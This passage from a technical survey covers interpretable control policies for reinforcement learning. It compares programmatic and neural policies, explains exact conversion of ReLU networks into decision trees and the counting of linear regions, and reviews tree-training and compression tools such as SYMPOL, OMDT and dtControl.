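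The second test used Karel, a grid world in which a robot moves, turns and handles markers. Earlier work had trained policies on grids of 8 × 8 or 12 × 12 cells and tested them on 100 × 100 grids, where programs did far better than networks. But the programs received input only from the cells next to the robot, while one network received the whole grid and another had a complicated memory. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the same local view as the programs, plus the robot's last action. It scored a perfect 1.00 on the large grids in four of the five tasks. The programs scored 1.00 in only two of those four tasks and averaged 0.21 and 0.45 in the other two. Both kinds of policy failed the fifth task on the large grid.

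In the third test, Parking, a car has to leave a space between two parked cars, and the gap is narrower in testing than in training. The programs are small state machines that switch between fixed manoeuvres. They succeeded in 26% of training cases and 16% of test cases. The networks' success rate fell further, from 86% to 18%, but they still solved slightly more test cases than the programs. Two of the 30 programs solved all 100 test cases, and none of the 15 networks did. Rajabpour and colleagues conclude that neither kind of policy generalises reliably on this task.

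They argue that the usual benchmarks compare programs and networks poorly, because the two differed in what they observed and how well they optimised the reward. They conjecture that NDPS programs would stop generalising if the search got better at maximising the return on the training tracks. They don't claim that programs have no advantage, and to show what programs can do, they propose a sparse maze that requires remembering visited cells. A language model wrote a breadth-first search that solved it at every size tested, while a network with memory averaged 0.09 out of 1 even on the training size. This comparison has a similar flaw, because the maze is meant for an agent that senses only nearby cells, but the program reads the complete map and the goal's position.

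This dispute is about performance in tests. It doesn't affect the other argument for programs, which is that they are easier to verify.

### What Verma and colleagues proved

Verma and colleagues proved two kinds of property, one of which limits sudden changes in the action. If the changes between the last six engine-speed readings add up to less than 0.006, the acceleration program's output changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next.

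The program is short enough to check this by hand. The derivative term can change by at most 48.79 × 0.006, or about 0.29. Switching between the two targets adds at most 0.16, and the remaining changes add less than 0.03, so the total change is at most about 0.48. A similar check on the network was not feasible in 2018. The network had three layers of 600 units, twice the width of any network Reluplex had been tried on.

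The other property bounds the size of the actions. For example, the acceleration output always lies between −54.53 and 53.03. Verma and colleagues admit that this is of little use in TORCS, because the simulator limits all actions to a much smaller range.

Neither property involves the car's movement, so proving them does not show that the car stays on the track. Showing that would require a model of the car's dynamics and, because the programs use past sensor readings, a verifier that treats those readings as part of the state.

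### Iterative local search

Larsen and Schmidt (2022), in *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search*, do not use a sketch. Their language is a set of functions and constants with types, such as number or true/false, and the search considers only programs in which the types match. It tries replacing each sub-expression of the current program with every valid expression up to a certain depth. The replacement can include the old sub-expression, so an edit can wrap new code around it.

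Each round starts from the previous program, so programs can grow well beyond the depth limit. This takes much less computation than one deep search. In the first experiment, a single round at depth five evaluated about as many programs as 20 rounds at depth four. Each round also adds training examples, as DAgger does.

They tested this on a pendulum that a motor has to swing up from below and then balance. The teacher was a network with two hidden layers of 24 units. After four rounds, the search found a short program that could do both. It multiplies sin θ by the cosine of an exponential, which looks odd, but the exponent is always 1 or −1. With ω for the angular velocity, the program therefore reduces to two cases:

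- if ω + exp(2 cos θ) > 1, apply a torque of −0.91 sin θ
- otherwise, apply a torque of 0.93 sin θ.

By round 56, the program had grown to 121 tokens and resembled the network more closely, but its return was only slightly higher. Stopping early would be better for verification, though Larsen and Schmidt verified neither version. Closer imitation also doesn't guarantee finding the simplest rule. When the teacher was instead a program handwritten in the same language, the search produced an effective policy but hadn't recovered the original program after ten rounds, probably because some regions of the state space supplied few examples.

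A more selective search would estimate which unfinished programs are worth completing. Shah, Zhan and colleagues do this in *Learning Differentiable Programs with Admissible Neural Heuristics* (2020) by filling the gaps in each program with small neural networks and training them. If the networks can't make the program accurate, ordinary code probably can't either. The researchers tested the method on classifying recorded behaviour, such as that of mice and flies, but not on control.

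### Programs written by language models

Since 2025, a growing number of papers have used language models to propose the programs. The models write ordinary Python, so nobody has to design a policy language or a sketch. Most of these papers also use no neural teacher. Instead, the model writes a program, a simulator scores it, and the model revises it. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2025) also shows the model images of how its programs behaved. In a car-racing game, these programs averaged 96.4 out of 100 on test tracks, compared with 94.5 for networks trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. On a lunar lander, they did slightly worse than PPO.

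Language models are weak at choosing good constants, so *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) has the model write the program's structure and a separate optimiser choose the constants, much as NDPS separates its templates from their parameters. *Code to Control* (2026) gives the model recorded trajectories from the task before the model writes its policies.

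The largest comparison is by Zheng, Ren and He (2026), in *Program Distillation*. They call the language model the teacher, but the programs do not copy the actions of a neural policy. Across 27 control tasks, programs written by the best model had an average normalised score of 0.728, compared with 0.656 for PPO. Most of the gap came from tasks with discrete actions. PPO was trained only once per task, for at most a million steps, so longer or repeated runs might narrow the gap. Changes to a program's structure succeeded about as often as changes to its constants, but a typical successful structural change contributed over six times as much to the total improvement.

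Few of these papers report more than scores in simulation. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code Evolution for Control*, present a 59-line lunar lander program that "can be directly inspected and verified", but they don't verify it. The program landed successfully in 70% of episodes, compared with 60% for PPO, but its average reward was lower. Hu and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues also assess their programs' control performance only by running them.

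*From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. It covers steel rolling, where the controller decides how much to reduce a slab's thickness in each pass, how long to wait between passes and how fast to roll. The SMT solver Z3 proved that none of the 174 programs ever rolls the slab thinner than the target, exceeds the permitted reduction or requests a negative reduction. The whole audit took a median of 0.05 seconds per program.

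These proofs cover the actions a program requests, not the resulting forces. The best program exceeded the mill's force or torque limits 13 times in 81 test cases, while a simple handwritten controller did so four times. Allowing unrestricted Python also made the programs harder to verify. The tool that translates programs for Z3 couldn't follow arrays or helper functions, so random testing had to cover many of the other properties. An early version of the tool wrongly reported that it had proved one property for 63 programs, because it kept outdated values for code it couldn't translate.

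The best program also got stuck in 5 of 42 unusual cases. In one, it had to roll a slab down to 2 millimetres and reached 5.400015. The largest permitted reduction was 3.4 millimetres, so the slab was 0.000015 millimetres too thick to finish in one pass. The program then kept requesting a reduction of 0.5 millimetres until the episode ended, but the simulator ignores reductions below 1 millimetre. All three proofs still hold, because the program never rolls the slab too thin while it is stuck. Siboni and colleagues point out that one more line in the specification, requiring a reduction of at least 1 millimetre whenever that much remains and is permitted, would have exposed the fault.

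## Converting a ReLU network exactly into linear pieces or a tree

A tree or program trained to imitate a network nearly always chooses a different action in some states. A ReLU network can instead be converted exactly, because it applies a single linear formula within each region of the state space. An algorithm can work out these formulas and regions from the weights and arrange them as an oblique tree that chooses the same action as the network in every state. The conversion needs no recordings or training, but the tree can be enormous.

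### Activation patterns

An activation pattern records which of a network's units are on. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, write it as a list of ones and zeros, one per unit, and count only the lists that some input actually produces. Fixing the pattern reduces the network to a single linear formula. For a network with two hidden layers, the output in state s is

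N(s) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁s + b₁) + b₂) + b₃.

The matrices W and vectors b hold the network's weights and biases. D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices with a one for each unit that is on and a zero for each unit that is off. As long as the same units stay on, everything except s is constant, and the expression multiplies out to As + c.

Each unit's input must also be above zero if the unit is on and at most zero if it is off. These inequalities are also linear in s, so the states that share a pattern form a polyhedron. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that each of these regions is convex for a network of any depth.

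### An example with two hidden units

Take a small cart-pole controller, with made-up weights, that reads only the pole's angle θ in degrees and its angular velocity ω in degrees per second. Its two hidden units compute

- h₁ = max(0, θ + ω)
- h₂ = max(0, ω − θ)

and its output is y = 2h₁ − h₂ − 10. It pushes right if y is above zero and left otherwise.

The lines θ + ω = 0 and ω = θ divide the plane into four regions, one for each activation pattern:

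| h₁ | h₂ | Region | Formula for y | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | θ + ω ≤ 0, ω ≤ θ | −10 | left |
| off | on | θ + ω ≤ 0, ω > θ | θ − ω − 10 | left |
| on | off | θ + ω > 0, ω ≤ θ | 2θ + 2ω − 10 | right if θ + ω > 5 |
| on | on | θ + ω > 0, ω > θ | 3θ + ω − 10 | right if 3θ + ω > 10 |

In the second row, ω is greater than θ, so y is below −10 and the controller always pushes left. The last formula comes from 2(θ + ω) − (ω − θ) − 10. The equivalent oblique tree is

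```
if θ + ω > 0:
    if ω − θ > 0:
        if 3θ + ω > 10:  push right
        else:            push left
    else:
        if θ + ω > 5:    push right
        else:            push left
else:
    push left
```

If the pole leans 2 degrees and is falling at 6 degrees per second, the hidden units give 8 and 4, so y = 16 − 4 − 10 = 2 and the network pushes right. The same input passes the tree's first two tests, and 3 × 2 + 6 = 12 is above 10, so the tree also pushes right.

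Deeper layers add boundaries that bend. Suppose the network had a second hidden layer with one unit, whose input is h₁ − h₂ − 4. Where both of the original units are on, this input equals 2θ − 4, so the new unit switches at θ = 2. Where only h₁ is on, it equals θ + ω − 4, so the unit switches along the line θ + ω = 4. The two pieces of the boundary meet at θ = ω = 2. Where h₁ is off, the input is at most −4, so the new unit is always off. This leaves only six of the eight on-off combinations of the three units possible.

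### The conversion algorithm

Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, give an algorithm that builds such a tree from the top down. Their controllers have one output score per action and choose the action with the highest score, an operation called argmax. Every node of the tree covers the set of states that pass all the tests above it, and the algorithm works as follows:

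1. Start with a root node that covers all states.
2. Go through the hidden units layer by layer, writing each unit's input as a linear formula in the state. Look for a unit that is on for some of the node's states and off for others.
3. If there is one, make the node a test of whether that unit's formula is above zero. Create a child node for each answer and return to step 2 for both.
4. If there is none, the output scores are linear formulas as well. If two actions can each have the highest score somewhere in the node's set, make the node a test of which of the two scores is higher. Create two children and continue with each.
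5. If one action has the highest score throughout the set, make the node a leaf with that action.

The pruning happens in step 2. If a unit can only be on, or can only be off, the algorithm writes this into the formulas for the next layer and adds no test. In the three-unit example, it would never test the second-layer unit where h₁ is off. For each check, the algorithm determines whether a list of linear inequalities has a solution. This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

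Step 4 handles the argmax exactly, because the difference between two linear scores is also linear. In the smallest network that Chang and colleagues convert, the scores of the three actions are 0.001, 0 and max(0, x). The tree first tests whether x is above zero. If it is not, the tree chooses the first action. If it is, the tree tests whether x is above 0.001, choosing the third action if so and the first if not. The second action never has the highest score, so it has no leaf.

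Chang and colleagues prove that the tree and the network agree on every input if both break ties between actions the same way. The tree may not be the smallest possible, because the algorithm splits on every unit that can switch, even when this doesn't change the action. In the two-unit example, it would also test ω − θ where h₁ is off, although the controller pushes left either way.

They call the result a "soft decision tree", which is misleading. The term usually means a tree in which every test sends an input down both branches with different weights, and the output is a weighted mixture of all the leaves. Here, each test passes its weighted sum through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, and checks whether the value is above 0.5, which happens exactly when the weighted sum is above zero. Every input therefore follows a single path to a leaf with a single action,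 as in any other oblique tree.

### Faster verification of the same policy

Chang and colleagues trained networks for ten million steps on two tasks from Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, and converted each network in less than a minute. In MountainCar, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The property to prove was that the car reaches the hilltop within T steps if it starts at rest anywhere between −0.11 and −0.10. In CartPole, the cart's position and the pole's angle both start between −0.1 and 0, with no velocity, and the pole has to be within 12 degrees of vertical at step T. This is weaker than the usual safety property because it ignores the cart's later position and all steps before T.

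They tried two ways of proving these properties. One puts T copies of the dynamics and the controller into a single formula and gives it to a solver. For a MountainCar network with one hidden unit, the solver exceeded the 60,000-second limit (almost 17 hours) when T was above 38. With the equivalent three-leaf tree, it reached T = 64. On CartPole, it couldn't go beyond T = 10 with any of the controllers.

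The other method advances one or two steps at a time, encloses the states reached in a rectangle, and starts again from that rectangle. This overestimates the reachable set but scales much better. The experiments used it for 200 steps of MountainCar and 25 of CartPole. Verifying the tree was up to 21 times faster than verifying the network on MountainCar and up to twice as fast on CartPole, and the advantage grew with the number of layers.

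The tree and the network compute the same function, so the difference comes from how much work the solver still has to do. For a hidden unit with input x, the solver receives an additional variable z and the conditions

z ≥ x, z ≥ 0, and (z = 0 or z = x).

The formula has an "or" for each ReLU unit at each step, representing the choice between on and off. The solver often has to rule out the same impossible combinations of these choices again at later steps. The conversion rules them out once, before the controller enters the loop. This leaves a set of conditions on the state that the solver can reuse at every step.

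This only helps while the tree is reasonably small. The CartPole trees grew faster with network size than the MountainCar trees, which Chang and colleagues attribute to CartPole's state having four variables instead of two. That probably also explains the smaller speed-up.

The baseline in these experiments was the original network, encoded as a formula and run in the same solver, which the team built from the SMT solver Z3 and the optimisation package Gurobi. The team left a wider comparison with the best verification tools for future work. The 21-fold speed-up is therefore evidence that conversion helps a general-purpose solver, but this approach may not be faster than a good network verifier.

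### Small networks as a way to write programs

An oblique tree with a linear formula in each leaf is also a short program of if-then-else statements. Orfanos and Lelis (2023) use this in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* to avoid searching for a program that imitates a teacher. They train a network small enough that its translation is a short program, and then translate it.

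Their theorem shows that the oblique tree their algorithm builds produces the same output as the network for every input. It covers fully connected networks with ReLU hidden units and a single output unit, which is either linear or logistic (for a choice between two classes). The proof goes layer by layer. Each node stores one unit's input as a formula P·s + v. The algorithm replaces this formula with zero on the branch where the unit is off and keeps it on the other branch. The formulas for the next layer are weighted sums of the stored ones, so they match the inputs to the network's units, through to the output. The method also extends to several outputs and to leaky ReLU units, which scale negative inputs down instead of setting them to zero.

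This algorithm tests every hidden unit on every path, unlike the algorithm of Chang and colleagues. Six units give a tree with 64 leaves, and 32 units would give 4.3 billion.

Small networks are often hard to train, but actor-critic methods soften the problem. These methods train an actor, which chooses the actions, together with a critic, which estimates returns and guides the actor's training. Only the actor ends up in the program, so Orfanos and Lelis combine an actor with six hidden units with a critic that has two layers of 256. The table compares the results with NDPS, with a version of VIPER that has linear formulas in its leaves, and with π-PRL, a method that trains a tree directly by gradient descent. The numbers are average returns over 100 episodes, and higher is better:

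| Task | VIPER, linear leaves | NDPS | π-PRL | 6 units, exact | 32 units, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −4.2 | −5.8 | −5.1 | −4.8 | −3.7 |
| Walker2d | 4,600 | 3,672 | 5,178 | 4,797 | 5,238 |
| Hopper | 2,052 | 1,646 | 3,535 | 3,715 | 3,749 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,485 | 3,569 | 10,773 | 7,741 | 11,428 |
| Ant | 4,505 | 4,875 | 5,680 | 4,263 | 5,665 |
| Swimmer | 362 | 335 | 340 | 366 | 271 |
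| BipedalWalker | 301 | 273 | 274 | 297 | 301 |
| Pendulum | −225 | −147 | −145 | −137 | −142 |

The six-unit networks beat NDPS on seven of the eight tasks and π-PRL on five, although π-PRL did much better on HalfCheetah. Each method had only three to five training runs per task, so the narrow margins are weak evidence that one method is better.

The programs in the last column are no longer exact copies, because Orfanos and Lelis ran the 32-unit networks and deleted every branch that no episode reached. The networks used roughly 200 to 5,000 activation patterns over 100 episodes, so the pruning removes almost the entire tree. A proof has to cover every reachable state, and the pruned tree may not match the network in reachable states that the test episodes missed.

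With a single hidden unit, the method produced a program for Mountain Car with continuous actions. The program has one test, which depends almost entirely on the velocity. One branch accelerates the car to the left, and in the other the velocity term is large enough to give full acceleration to the right. The program is almost the same as "accelerate left if the car is moving left, otherwise accelerate right". This simplified rule averaged 92.2 and the exact program 92.8, both above the score of 90 that counts as solving the task.

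Programs obtained this way can't contain loops, and the user has to set their structure by choosing the network's size. On six of the eight tasks, the leaves also apply tanh to their results to limit the size of the actions, so a verifier would have to handle a smooth nonlinear function in every leaf. Orfanos and Lelis measured returns but didn't verify the programs or test whether people find them readable.

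### How many regions a network has

The size of an exact tree depends mainly on how many activation patterns the network can produce. With one hidden layer of n units and d state variables, each unit draws one flat boundary through the state space, and the maximum number of regions is

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k units out of n. Nearly any choice of weights reaches this maximum. For two units and two variables, it gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, as in the worked example. For 64 units, it gives 2,081 regions with two state variables and 5.1 billion with eight. For large n, the count is close to nᵈ/d!, so the number of state variables matters far more than the number of units.

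Deeper networks can be much harder to convert because they can have many more linear regions. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) proves that the maximum number of regions grows exponentially with the number of layers, but only polynomially with their width. With two state variables and four layers of 16 units, its lower bound guarantees that some choice of weights produces at least 35.9 million regions. The same 64 units in a single layer produce at most 2,081.

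Chang and colleagues' bound on the size of their trees has the same structure. It multiplies together the one-layer counts for all the hidden layers, then multiplies the result by two for every action. For a cart-pole network with two layers of eight units, the product over the layers is 163 × 163 = 26,569. Doubling the width raises it to 6.3 million. They describe this as polynomial growth in the width, which is correct for a fixed number of layers and state variables, but the exponent is the number of state variables times the number of hidden layers, which is eight for this network.

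The order of the layers also seems to matter. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, prove an upper bound on the number of regions, and narrowing a layer near the input generally lowers this bound more than narrowing one near the output. If the first layer has only one unit, for instance, all later boundaries are parallel. The true maximum may not behave the same way, but their region counts for small trained image classifiers with 22 hidden units followed a similar pattern. A narrow first layer may therefore help keep the tree small, if the network still learns the task.

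Ordinary networks have far fewer regions than the worst case. Hanin and Rolnick find that a network with N units typically has about Nᵈ/d! regions, however the units are arranged in layers. For the network with four layers of 16 units, that is 2,048 regions instead of 35.9 million. They prove an upper bound of this form for networks with random weights, under conditions on the size of the gradients and the spread of the constants. For trained networks, the evidence is experimental. A network with three layers of 32 units began with about 4,608 regions on a plane, as the formula predicts. Training it to memorise random labels for points on that plane increased the number by only a small factor.

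Those experiments used image classification and random points, but policies seem to behave similarly. In *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) trained policies with 18 architectures, containing 32 to 192 units, on four simulated locomotion tasks. They counted how many region boundaries a policy crosses during an episode. The number of crossings was roughly proportional to the number of units. Along the paths the final policy takes, the number of crossings rose by only about 50% during training.

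The regions were also about as dense along paths of random actions as along the trained policy's own paths. Most leaves of an exact tree therefore probably cover states that the controller never visits. For a safety proof, starting the conversion from the set of safe states instead of the whole state space can avoid some of these leaves. The proof fails anyway if the system leaves that set, so the controller's actions outside it don't matter.

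It is hard to predict whether a particular network will convert to a manageable tree. Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting regions exactly is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, so an efficient method is very unlikely to exist. With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether a network has more than one region is NP-hard.

The count also depends on the definition of a region, and Stargalla and colleagues found six in use. In their example, a network with six hidden units computes max(−y, min(0, −x)). The network has seven activation patterns but only three different linear formulas for its output, so a tree that separates every pattern would have seven leaves for a function with three pieces.

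### The value and the cost of an exact copy

The exact tree and the network choose the same action in every state, so they produce the same closed-loop trajectories. Any property proved for the tree, including safety, stability and return, therefore holds for the network under the same model of the dynamics. Likewise, if a solver finds a start state from which the tree drops the pole, the network also drops it from there. A tree trained by imitation gives neither guarantee without a further argument about how far it differs from the network.

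Because the tree and network are equivalent, the tree can be used only for the proof while the network remains the controller, as Chang and colleagues suggest. Keeping the network is also practical because their trees took longer to compute an action as the networks gained layers. However, the equivalence assumes exact arithmetic, and computers round, so the tree and network could disagree in states extremely close to a boundary.

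An exact conversion has to preserve all of the network's behavior, including its mistakes, and can remove only redundant tests, so the tree can't be simpler than the policy it copies. Bastani and colleagues' cart-pole tree was small, with three nodes, because imitation allowed it to leave out behavior the task did not require.

Exact trees are also hard to read because most of their tests combine all the state variables, with coefficients that come from multiplying weight matrices. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) extends exact conversion to convolutional and recurrent networks, but acknowledges that the trees may be too complex to understand. The paper instead uses them to calculate how much each input contributes to the output, and reports that image tasks may still be too large for the method.

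Units with smooth activation functions, such as tanh, can't be converted exactly in this way. Monke and colleagues note that straight segments can replace each curve, but a close fit may need so many segments that building the tree becomes infeasible. The tree would also only approximate the network, so proofs about the tree would not automatically apply to the network.

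## Building tree controllers without imitating a network

As in the corridor task, the best policy for a small tree may not be the one that matches the teacher most closely. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* describes a maze in which every move has a 10% chance of going astray. The optimal policy reaches the exit in 12.8 steps on average, but needs a tree of depth 4. The best tree of depth 2 takes 13.3 steps. It avoids a staircase-shaped corner of the maze and acts badly if a stray move puts it there.

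Imitating the optimal policy instead can produce a worse tree. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a slippery grid with holes in it. On a 12 × 12 grid, *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* gave VIPER a perfect teacher and a depth limit of 3. The resulting tree scored 0.19, on a scale where random moves score 0 and the optimal policy scores 1. A tree of the same depth, optimised for return, scored 0.68. VIPER had used some of its eight leaves on a part of the grid that the teacher often crosses but that the agent hardly ever reaches when it follows the tree.

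### Why trees are hard to train directly

Reinforcement learning improves a network by changing its weights slightly in the direction that raises the return. This doesn't work for an ordinary tree, because a small change to a threshold usually has no effect, and when it does, it switches the action completely. Changing the test at the root is more disruptive, because it sends states into subtrees that were fitted to other states.

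Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, review earlier methods of training tree controllers directly. Some grow the tree one test at a time and never revise a test, so early mistakes remain. Others train a soft tree, which blends the outputs of all its leaves, and then convert it into an ordinary tree. This conversion can reduce performance as much as distillation does. In experiments by Marton, Grams and colleagues, a soft tree's score on cart-pole fell from a perfect 500 to 128 after conversion.

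A teacher network avoids the problem by turning control into classification. Once the network has labelled each state with an action, CART can fit a tree without gradients. Bastani and colleagues argue that networks are useful here because they are easier to train, even when a tree could represent an equally good policy. Their cart-pole tree fits this argument, since a policy that needs only three nodes was still hard to find.

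### SYMPOL

Marton and colleagues' own method, SYMPOL, trains an axis-aligned tree by gradient without softening it. They introduce it in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*. It starts by writing the tree as arithmetic. For a tree with a single test, of whether ω is above a threshold τ, the formula is

action = a₁S + a₂(1 − S), with S = round(σ(ω − τ)).

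Here σ is the sigmoid function, so S is 1 if the state passes the test and 0 if it fails. In a deeper tree, each leaf's action is multiplied by S or 1 − S for each test on the path to that leaf. The product of these factors is 1 for the leaf that the state reaches and 0 for all the others.

The choice of variable also has to be trainable. Each test therefore stores a threshold and a score for every state variable, and uses the variable with the highest score. If training raises another variable's score above the current one's, the test switches to that variable.

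Rounding and picking the highest score both have a slope of zero almost everywhere, so an exact gradient would be no use for training. SYMPOL uses the straight-through operator, which applies these operations when computing the action but ignores them when computing the gradient. For example, if ω is 0.2 above the threshold, the sigmoid gives 0.55, which rounds to S = 1, but the gradient uses the sigmoid's slope of about 0.25. The gradient is only approximate, but the policy is an ordinary tree throughout training and needs no conversion afterwards.

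The rest of the training is standard PPO with a few changes for stability. The critic is still a neural network, as in Orfanos and Lelis's method. As training proceeds, SYMPOL increases the number of steps it collects between updates by a factor of up to 128, so that a few unusual episodes are less likely to change a test near the root. It also keeps shrinking the variables' scores, which makes it easier for a test to switch to a different variable later.

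The table shows average returns over five training runs with five test episodes each. The distilled trees come from a DAgger-style method, and higher is better:

| Policy | Cart-pole | Acrobot | Lunar lander | Mountain car | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYMPOL | 500 | −80 | −57 | 94 | −323 |
| Distilled, depth 5 | 446 | −97 | −197 | 97 | −1,251 |
| Distilled, depth 8 | 476 | −75 | −150 | 96 | −854 |
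| Neural network | 500 | −72 | 241 | 95 | −191 |

SYMPOL's trees had 50.5 nodes on average after redundant tests were removed, compared with 60.3 and 291.6 for the distilled trees. Its advantage comes mainly from pendulum and lunar lander. On lunar lander, even the SYMPOL tree performs poorly, far below Vasic and colleagues' best VIPER tree.

Distillation did about as well as SYMPOL on three of five grid-world tasks, but the policies for the other two were harder to imitate. In an empty room with random starting positions, SYMPOL scored 0.964 and the deeper distilled tree 0.845. In a room with a gap in a wall of lava, SYMPOL scored 0.953, the distilled tree 0.799, and the network itself only 0.760.

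A high-scoring teacher isn't always easy to copy, either. When Marton and colleagues replaced PPO with A2C, a less stable training algorithm, the cart-pole network and SYMPOL both still scored 500, but the score of the depth-8 tree distilled from the network fell from 476 to 223.

Training a tree directly does not make it safe, and König and colleagues developed VESPA to verify and repair SYMPOL trees. In one grid world, Marton and colleagues could see from the tree that the agent had learned to follow a wall instead of looking for the goal. It got stuck when they moved the goal or the lava. Networks trained on the task had the same fault, but it was not visible in their weights.

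### Optimal trees for a known model

If the system has a finite number of states and its probabilities are known, an optimiser can search for the best tree of a given size. Such a system is called a Markov decision process (MDP). For each state and action, it specifies the probability of every next state and the expected reward r(s, a). The 2023 method, OMDT, builds on a standard way of solving MDPs by linear programming. Its main variables are x(s, a), which measure how often the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits counting less. The task is to maximise

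Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to a balance condition for every state:

Σₐ x(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a) x(s′, a).

The left side is how often the policy leaves state s. The right side is the probability of starting in s plus the discounted frequency of arriving from all other states and actions, where γ is the discount factor.

OMDT then adds yes-or-no variables for the tree. Constraints assign each test one state variable and one threshold, assign each leaf one action, and force x(s, a) to be zero unless a is the action at the leaf that s reaches. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, which a commercial solver such as Gurobi can handle.

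While it runs, the solver keeps the best tree found so far and an upper bound on the return of any tree of that size. Once the tree's return is within 0.01% of the bound, the solver has proved the tree optimal to within that margin. At depth 3, it did this within two hours for seven of 13 test problems, taking from two seconds to about 42 minutes. The proof is about expected return in the model, so it shows that the tree is safe only to the extent that the reward captures safety.

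After two hours, OMDT's trees were at least as good as VIPER's on 11 of the 13 problems, and on eight they came close to the best policy of any size. The clearest failure was tic-tac-toe against a random opponent. The game had 2,424 states, which gave OMDT's optimization program 218,175 constraints. OMDT's tree scored 0.43, while VIPER reached 0.80 in 21 seconds.

A later tool, dtPaynt, scales better. It first computes the best policy without requiring it to fit in a small tree. If an SMT solver finds a tree of the right depth for that policy, the search ends. Otherwise, dtPaynt splits the possible trees into two groups and repeats the process for each, discarding any group whose best policy can't beat the best tree found so far. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* found dtPaynt about as good as OMDT on small problems and never worse on the larger ones. dtPaynt has handled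 models with around a million states when a small tree was good enough. Most runs in the comparison with OMDT reached the 20-minute limit before the search finished, so those trees were not proven optimal.

### Compressing a controller that is already correct

Other tools start from a controller that is safe by construction. They divide the state space into small cells, work out which actions are safe in each cell, and store them in a table. The table can have millions of rows, too many for the small processors that run most controllers. *dtControl* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2020) converts such tables into trees.

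dtControl keeps splitting until every leaf is correct for all its cells, so the tree keeps the table's safety guarantee. Tree learning normally tolerates some training errors in order to generalise. Many tables allow several actions per cell, and the tree can be much smaller if it needs only one of them. dtControl's most effective rule for choosing, MaxFreq, picks the allowed action that is most common among the cells at the current node.

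| Controller | Rows in table | Leaves, keeping all allowed actions | Leaves, one action per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 271 | 127 | 6 |
| Heating for ten rooms | 26,244 | 8,649 | 4 |
| Cruise control | 295,615 | 494 | 2 |
| Truck with trailer | 1,386,211 | 169,195 | 21,598 |
| Aircraft | 2,135,056 | 456,929 | (table has only one) |

The heating tree reads the temperature in only two of the ten rooms, so the other eight don't need sensors. The cruise-control tree performs poorly because of its choice of actions. According to *dtControl 2.0* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2021), it only ever slows the car to its minimum speed, which is safe but doesn't meet the other goal of staying close to the car in front. An 11-node tree with tests based on the equations of motion kept all the allowed actions and performed optimally.

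Choosing any allowed action is enough for safety, but it can fail when the controller has to reach a goal. For example, if waiting and advancing are both allowed, a tree that always waits never reaches the goal.

Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026), in *dtControl 2+ε*, extend the tool to MDPs and let the user give up a little performance for a smaller tree. The tree's value from the initial state, such as its probability of reaching a goal, must be within ε of the optimum. The method has four steps:

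1. Storm, a program that computes exact or near-exact probabilities for MDPs, finds the optimal value and an optimal policy.
2. The tool lists good actions for each state. It drops states that the policy never reaches and states where even the worst choices from then on would change the value by less than ε.
3. It fits a tree to the remaining states and prunes it.
4. Storm computes the value of the finished tree. If this is more than ε from the optimum, the tool simplifies less aggressively and tries again.

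In one example, a robot crosses a hillside with obstacles and has a 10% chance of sliding south on each move. The exact tree has 33 nodes. Dropping irrelevant states reduces it to 21 without loss, and allowing ε = 0.001 reduces it to five. The robot goes up to the top edge, then right, then down.

Kinská and colleagues tested the tool on 38 problems, most with between 40,000 and 500,000 states, and kept the smallest tree from 12 settings for each. With ε = 0, 15 of the trees had at most 15 nodes. With ε = 0.01, 30 did, and 18 of those had a single node. A single-node tree always tries the same action and picks at random when that action is unavailable. Such a tree can be nearly optimal because most of the choices in these problems hardly matter, so the small trees reflect the problems as much as the tool.

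The allowance also weakens a safety guarantee. If the optimal policy never enters an unsafe state, a tree with ε = 0.01 may still enter one in up to 1% of runs.

### When a neural teacher helps

In 2018, training a tree controller seemed to require a neural network to imitate, even for cart-pole. Bastani and colleagues compared VIPER, which trains a tree to imitate such a teacher, with a version of fitted Q-iteration that retrains a tree at every step with the help of a neural Q-function. The comparison counted the episodes used to train VIPER's teacher, but VIPER still reached the maximum return of 200, while fitted Q-iteration had reached only 104.3 after 200,000 episodes. SYMPOL now solves the longer, 500-step version of cart-pole without a teacher.

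Results on other tasks are mixed. Vos and Verwer propose another direct method, DTPO, which calculates how each action probability should change and then fits a new tree to the adjusted probabilities. With at most 16 leaves, DTPO averaged 494 on cart-pole and VIPER averaged 367. But VIPER's teacher averaged only 306, so the gap is probably due more to a bad teacher than to a flaw in imitation. On a pendulum with two possible pushes, where VIPER had a good teacher, it scored much higher than DTPO (−207 against −628).

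Two possible pushes and 16 leaves were enough to score −207, so the distilled trees that scored −1,251 and −854 with continuous forces in SYMPOL's pendulum results were probably large enough for the task but badly fitted. Better distillation might have closed much of the gap.

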